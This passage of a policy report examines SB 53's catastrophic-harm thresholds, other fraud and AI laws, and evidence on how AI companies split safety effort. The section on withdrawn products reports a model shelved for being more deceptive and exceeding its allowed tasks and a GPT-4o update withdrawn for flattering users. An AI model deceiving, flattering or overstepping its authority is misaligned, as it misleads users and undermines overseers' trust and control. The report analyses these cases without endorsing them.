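
The act's definition of theft includes theft by false pretences, which covers many scams. Fraud can therefore count as catastrophic under California law, but only if the AI runs it without meaningful human oversight and one incident causes more than $1 billion in losses or meets the casualty threshold.

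| Invented event | Could it count under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent attacks a payment network on its own and causes $1.2 billion in losses | Yes |
| Human hackers direct every step of the same attack, with AI help | Probably not, because people are overseeing the AI |
| AI helps with 1.2 million separate scams that take $1,000 each | No, although the total is also $1.2 billion |
| A chatbot gives expert help with a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people | Yes |
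| Sixty people die by suicide after separate conversations with a chatbot | No |

The hardest case would be one AI agent that stole from 1.2 million people in a single automated campaign. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". A court could treat the campaign as one incident because one system planned and ran it, or as 1.2 million incidents because each victim lost money in a separate transaction.

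New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state later amended the act to closely follow California's definition, which lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people. The act takes effect in January 2027.

SB 53's requirements and penalties are modest compared with the events it describes. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The act doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

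The legal threshold is far lower than the companies' own, so a danger can fall within a company's legal duties and still be too small for its main safety framework. The law's figure of more than 50 casualties is a small fraction of the thousands in OpenAI's main framework, and Covid-19, which Anthropic uses as its comparison for new kinds of weapons, killed more than 100,000 times that many people. The companies handle the difference with separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 outside its scaling policy.

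### Why count only single incidents?

One reason to count single incidents is that their causes are easier to establish. After a $1.2 billion attack, investigators can examine the computers involved and ask the developer for its records. For 1.2 million scams, many of them never reported, they would need to find out which model each scammer used, if any, and whether the scam would have worked without it.

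A single-incident rule is also easier to administer. If the law added up a year's losses instead, it would mostly identify popular products. A chatbot with 800 million users would pass $1 billion once misuse cost slightly more than $1.25 per user, while a model ten times as dangerous per user, but with only 8 million users, would cause about $100 million in losses, well below the threshold. Developers also couldn't tell in advance whether they were covered, because that would depend on how many people misused the model and how much they stole.

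The objection to the single-incident rule is that victims lose just as much when the losses are spread across many incidents. In the cyber harm model by Anterola and colleagues, attacks that cost more than $1 billion each on average account for less than 0.02 percent of the harm AI adds. A legislator who used the rule to find the most costly cybercrime would miss nearly all of it. It is also odd to ignore total losses because a product is popular, since the developer of a popular product can often prevent the most harm.

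The objection is strong if SB 53 is supposed to cover all serious harm from AI, but much weaker if other laws deal adequately with the rest. A better rule for distributed harm might also work without a threshold. For example, lawmakers could require every large developer to report how many accounts it closes for fraud, without first deciding how much fraud is catastrophic.

### Laws on everyday harm

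Fraud law has long added small losses together. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to defraud that use phone calls or the internet, and it sets no minimum loss. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms as the total loss rises, and when there are ten or more victims. A criminal who takes $1,000 from each of 10,000 people therefore faces punishment for a $10 million scheme. But these laws target people who take part in the fraud. An AI developer that didn't intend to help usually isn't liable, even if better safeguards would have stopped the scheme.

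The US Take It Down Act of 2025 applies even when there is only one victim. It makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made fake. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

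The act has gaps that matter for the Grok case. It covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini usually falls outside it. It applies to publishing an image or threatening to, but not to making one in private. A platform has to remove an image only after someone complains, and by then strangers may have saved it. Britain goes further and makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent.

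The FTC's consumer protection powers are broader. It can act against practices that deceive people, or that cause substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Unfairness* (1980), an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". This is almost the reverse of the single-incident rule, and it could apply to an AI company whose weak safeguards expose millions of people to modest losses.

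In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. In 2026 it began investigating AI developers' safety practices more generally. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies.

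These inquiries show that a consumer protection agency can also examine companies' safeguards against catastrophe. If a company falsely tells customers that its model is well protected, the FTC can call that deceptive whether the danger is a scam or a cyberattack. The inquiries don't establish that any company broke the law.

### Europe's list and the proposals in Congress

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. The impact can result from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The definition sets no fixed number of deaths or dollars, so a harm that spreads widely can qualify without a single large incident.

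The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the act, names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By signing the code, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation for its models in Europe. That risk closely resembles one that OpenAI had removed from its own framework three months before the code came out.

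Under the code, developers must also consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to public mental health and risks from child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. This goes well beyond the American definitions. But developers make the initial judgement about whether such a harm is systemic, so the code's effect on everyday misuse depends on how firmly the European Commission, which gained enforcement powers in August 2026, questions their judgements.

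In the United States, the main proposals in Congress in early December 2026 focus on the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's definition would still apply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with a similar focus, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development.

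The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering smaller harms, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent deceived and robbed someone when its user hadn't asked it to, the victim might have a claim against the developer. The draft would probably help less with ordinary scams, because in those the model does what the scammer intends.

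## How do AI companies divide their safety effort?

No leading AI company publishes a budget that separates everyday misuse from catastrophic risk. A company's published rules show which dangers could make it delay a model, but not how it divides its staff, money and computing power. Outsiders have to estimate the division from research papers, account bans, job adverts and release decisions, each of which covers only part of the safety work.

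### What companies reveal about spending

The closest thing to a published split of safety effort covers one company for one week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, while research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent. The 6 percent figure covers all safety work, from scams to weapons, without dividing it by type.

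Safety research could still cost a lot of money. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, about 60 percent of its computing costs went to research and development, and the rest to serving customers. If that ratio still held, and the week in July was typical, safety research would have used about $360 million of computing power in the quarter ($10 billion × 0.6 × 0.06).

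The 6 percent figure may leave out much of the work on everyday misuse. Software that scans conversations for scams runs while a model is serving customers, so a company might count it as part of serving them rather than as research. In that case, Anthropic could double its fraud scanning without changing the figure.

Financial accounts don't show how companies divide their safety effort either. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs. None of the three breakdowns has a separate line for safety, although MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

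Some grants are public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works mainly on large-scale risks, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the index's survey, OpenAI described a $2 million fund for outside research on AI and mental health. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with society's resilience to AI as a core focus. That is at least 500 times as much, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more OpenAI cares about catastrophe, because the foundation also funds medical research and its resilience work includes safety standards for young people's use of AI.

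### Published research

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They sorted the papers with help from an AI model and found that 1,178, about one in eight, concerned safety or reliability.

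Company research increasingly focused on work before release, such as training models to behave as intended and testing them. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, compared with 6 percent of university papers. The researchers identified papers on these problems by searching titles and abstracts for words related to subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright.

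The study shows that companies publish little about how their products affect people once they are on sale. It doesn't show how they divide their effort between everyday misuse and catastrophe, because the 4 percent and the other 96 percent don't match those categories. A paper on AI that invents court cases counts towards the 4 percent, although it involves no misuse. Papers on training a model to refuse scammers or terrorists would probably both count as work before release.

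Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives are part of the reason companies publish so little about the harm their products do, since studying it may lose them customers or help the people suing them. Universities publish almost as little for a different reason, which is that only the companies have the conversation logs and internal incident reports. Companies may also have a legitimate reason not to publish, because a detailed paper on how they catch scammers would help scammers evade them.

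A newer count, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covers publications up to the end of 2025. Finke gave an AI model the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had it judge whether each was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke was surprised by the fall, given Anthropic's reputation, but suggested that its product teams might simply have started to publish more.

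Readers of a forum copy of Finke's analysis found another explanation. The count had missed a separate blog where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. One reader also pointed out that leading companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 projects to improve its models, and publishes all 20 safety projects but only five of the others. Safety would make up 80 percent of its publications but only 20 percent of its projects. If the company then stopped publishing those five, safety's share of publications would rise to 100 percent, even though its projects hadn't changed.

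Finke treated safety as a single category, so even a perfect count would not show how companies divide their effort between everyday misuse and catastrophic risk.

### The harms people expect and the harms on record

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the dangers that people in AI write about with the ones that have made the news. They extracted 2,863 distinct risks from 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on Hugging Face. They then compared these with 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 earlier frameworks and with 869 real incidents that volunteers had catalogued from press reports.

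Developers wrote mostly about technical problems, such as bias and the limits of their models. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15 percent of recorded incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both groups mentioned them less often than one would expect from the record. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

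This is fair evidence that people who build and study AI pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and most uploaders put little thought into the risks. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, about 85 percent had nothing substantive in that section, usually because the developer had not filled in the standard template.

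The comparison also can't show that researchers worry too much about catastrophe, because a catalogue of past incidents is a poor guide to disasters too rare to have happened yet. Press reports don't reflect how common each everyday harm is either, since reporters are more likely to cover a fake video of a celebrity than another voice-clone call.

### Account bans

Enforcement figures are the most impressive numbers companies publish about everyday misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as it reported for the previous half-year.

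| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million | 7.9 times |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 | 7.7 times |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 | 25 times |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% | |

The number of bans doesn't measure harm. Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, and it counts these together with fraud, so a student who gets round a regional block counts the same as someone running a romance scam. A criminal who opens accounts automatically could add 10,000 bans, while one who robs 50 people through a single account adds one. The total can also rise because Claude has more users or because Anthropic has become better at spotting the same amount of abuse.

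Ban counts don't measure effort either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, or about 63,000 a day. If a person spent one minute on each, Anthropic would need about 130 people doing only this for eight hours a day, seven days a week. Software presumably closes most of the accounts, and once it is running, another million bans may take little extra work. But investigating one person who might be planning a chemical attack could take a team several weeks and lead to only one ban.

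The appeals suggest that bans may have become less accurate. Anthropic reversed one in 31 appealed bans in late 2025 and more than one in ten in early 2026. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The real number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and scammers can open another account instead. But it could easily be higher than 42,000, since some honest users will have switched to a competitor instead of appealing.

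Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, software had recognised a copy of a known abuse image. The figure for the previous half-year, 5,005, counts pieces of content instead of reports, so the two figures can't be compared.

OpenAI publishes similar child-safety figures. It sent NCMEC about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. That is five times Anthropic's total for 2026, but ChatGPT has far more users. Google's child-safety totals cover all its services together, so they can't be compared with either company's.

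For other kinds of misuse, OpenAI and Google mainly describe cases. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks in about 20 months, including scam operations, hackers and political propagandists. In January 2025, Google's threat analysts described how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had tried to use its Gemini models. These reports give much more detail about who misuses AI and how than a total number of bans would. But the companies choose which cases to publish, so the mix of cases in a report doesn't show how investigators divided their time.

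### Staff

The most quoted headcount of 2026 comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which argued that investment in safety roles is tiny next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that about 373 of more than 11,000 employees (3.4 percent) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety. The summary also cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

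However, the count doesn't define a safety job. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 60 research how to keep powerful AI under control, 40 test models for weapons knowledge, and 150 enforce the rules against scams and abuse.

| Who counts as safety staff | Share of employees | Share of safety staff on everyday misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Control researchers only | 2.0% | 0% |
| Control researchers and weapons testers | 3.3% | 0% |
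| All three groups | 8.3% | 60% |

An outsider could say that this company ignores everyday misuse or that it assigns most of its safety staff to it, depending only on the definition used. Counting the contractors who review reported content would change the figures again.

Companies could clarify how they divide their safety effort, but they mostly haven't. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked them for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety research team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI's list included teams for preparedness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and preventing AI from scheming. It included no fraud team, but one wouldn't have belonged in an answer about technical safety research.

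AI companies have closed teams working on both catastrophic risks and everyday harms. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which worked on everyday problems such as bias. Some staff from both teams moved to other teams, so the closures don't necessarily mean that the work stopped. OpenAI's broken promise shows that a public pledge is poor evidence of the resources a company will provide.

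Job adverts at least show that companies want specialists in both everyday misuse and catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams* role offers $245,000 to $285,000 a year to write the company's fraud rules, design enforcement systems and work with the engineers who build detection software. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a $555,000 job for a head of preparedness to oversee its work on biological, hacking and other severe risks. The difference in pay reflects the seniority of the roles as much as the companies' priorities.

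As Epoch AI points out, a job advert shows a role a company is trying to fill, not who already works there. One listing can lead to ten hires or none. Headcounts are also misleading because a single analyst, like the one in the fraud post, writes guidelines that software may then apply to millions of conversations.

Former employees can say more than an advert, though they tend to discuss total safety effort rather than how it is divided. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton's main worry is AI that humans can't control. Competition probably also leads companies to underinvest in fraud work, except where scams drive away paying customers or bring lawsuits.

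### Delayed and withdrawn products

The largest cost of safety may be sales lost to delayed releases, which may never appear in a safety budget. Suppose a new model would add 10 percent to a company's $30 billion in yearly sales. Releasing it six weeks late would cost about $350 million, enough to pay 1,000 people $350,000 each for a year. The releases a company is willing to delay are therefore some of the best evidence of its priorities.

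| Decision | Reason | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o (April 2025) | The model flattered users too much | Everyday, unintended |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s (November 2025) | Concern about teenagers' safety, after lawsuits over suicides | Everyday, unintended |
| X limits Grok's image feature (January 2026) | Sexualised images of real people | Everyday misuse |
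| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Poor results in alignment tests | Misalignment, small or catastrophic |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November 2026) | Security and alignment | Mostly catastrophic |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (November 2026) | Misuse filters need improvement | Misuse, probably the severe kind |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. An AI agent that exceeds its authority might delete a small firm's files, and a much more capable one might break into a power company. OpenAI's decision not to release the model as planned protects against both, so it belongs partly to work on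 everyday harm and partly to work on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's decisions lean further towards preventing catastrophe. Amodei announced in November that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Better security makes it harder for a hostile government to steal a model, but does little to stop scam calls. The pause on general releases concerns misuse. The strongest filters on Anthropic's current public model cover biology and hacking, so those are probably the ones that need work. Better hacking filters would also hinder ordinary criminals.

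A delay can have a smaller effect than its length suggests. Smaller research projects at Anthropic are continuing, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Governments can also impose delays. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June.

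In their 2026 decisions on alignment and security, the companies acted before the public had suffered the harm they feared. They made all three decisions on everyday harm after a product was in use and people had complained. This difference is partly sensible, since a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot but can't undo a pandemic. But it means that companies in effect rely on the first people harmed to reveal an everyday problem.

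There are exceptions. OpenAI told the institute that it now tests new models before release for how they handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using long simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies. The company doesn't appear to have held back a major model because of the results.

### How the companies compare

The institute's index gives each company separate grades for current harms and for existential safety. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

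| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. The grades don't measure how much effort companies put into each problem, so this result doesn't show that they neglect the larger danger. The existential grade depends on whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that outperforms people. Nobody yet knows how to write such a plan, so a company could devote nine tenths of its safety staff to the problem and still get a D.

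The grade for current harms covers much more than misuse, combining safety benchmarks with privacy, labels on AI-made content, military contracts and the company's record of serious incidents. The reviewers marked xAI down for Grok's sexual images, including images of minors, and criticised Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety. None of the nine indicators measures how often criminals succeed in using a model for fraud. The institute says the grade probably understates real harm, since benchmarks miss harms such as self-harm and wrongful deaths.

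Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead on both current harms and existential safety, and xAI and Mistral fail both. If companies differed mainly in how they divided a similar amount of effort, those that did well on one measure should tend to do badly on the other. The opposite pattern suggests that they differ more in how seriously they take safety as a whole. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fit this pattern less well, since both got a C− for current harms but failed on existential safety. With only nine companies, and some reviewers grading both subjects, this evidence is only suggestive.

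### What would settle it

The evidence suggests that the leading companies' decisions to delay training or release in autumn 2026 were mostly about severe misuse and misalignment. Their day-to-day enforcement deals with enormous numbers of accounts, many of which probably have no connection to anything catastrophic. Nobody outside the companies can say which of these two kinds of work takes more staff or money.

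Four disclosures would go most of the way:

- the number of full-time staff and contractors working mainly on everyday misuse, mainly on catastrophic risk, or on both
- the computing power used for safety research, and separately for scanning customers' conversations
- bans by reason, with an estimate of how many separate people or groups were behind them
- every release or training run delayed for safety, with its length and the danger that caused it

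The "both" category matters because many safeguards address both everyday misuse and catastrophic risk. If a company has 25 people on everyday misuse, 35 on catastrophic risk and 40 on shared systems, the everyday share is anywhere from 25 to 65 percent, depending on how it assigns the 40. By publishing all three numbers, the company can avoid implying that the division is exact.

Some of this would be easy to check. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host outside evaluators, who would have access comparable to its own risk staff's and would verify figures such as its use of computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

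In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, including the hours used, the type of work and the model involved, and publish totals. They want to use the logs to verify a slowdown in AI development, but one more label on each job would also show whether it concerned everyday misuse, catastrophe or both.

Their method may be too coarse for that purpose. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect a fall in research on more capable models from 66 to 20 percent of computing power, as in their example. But all of Anthropic's safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in July, so an error of similar size could hide all of it. Staff records would be a better source for the split.
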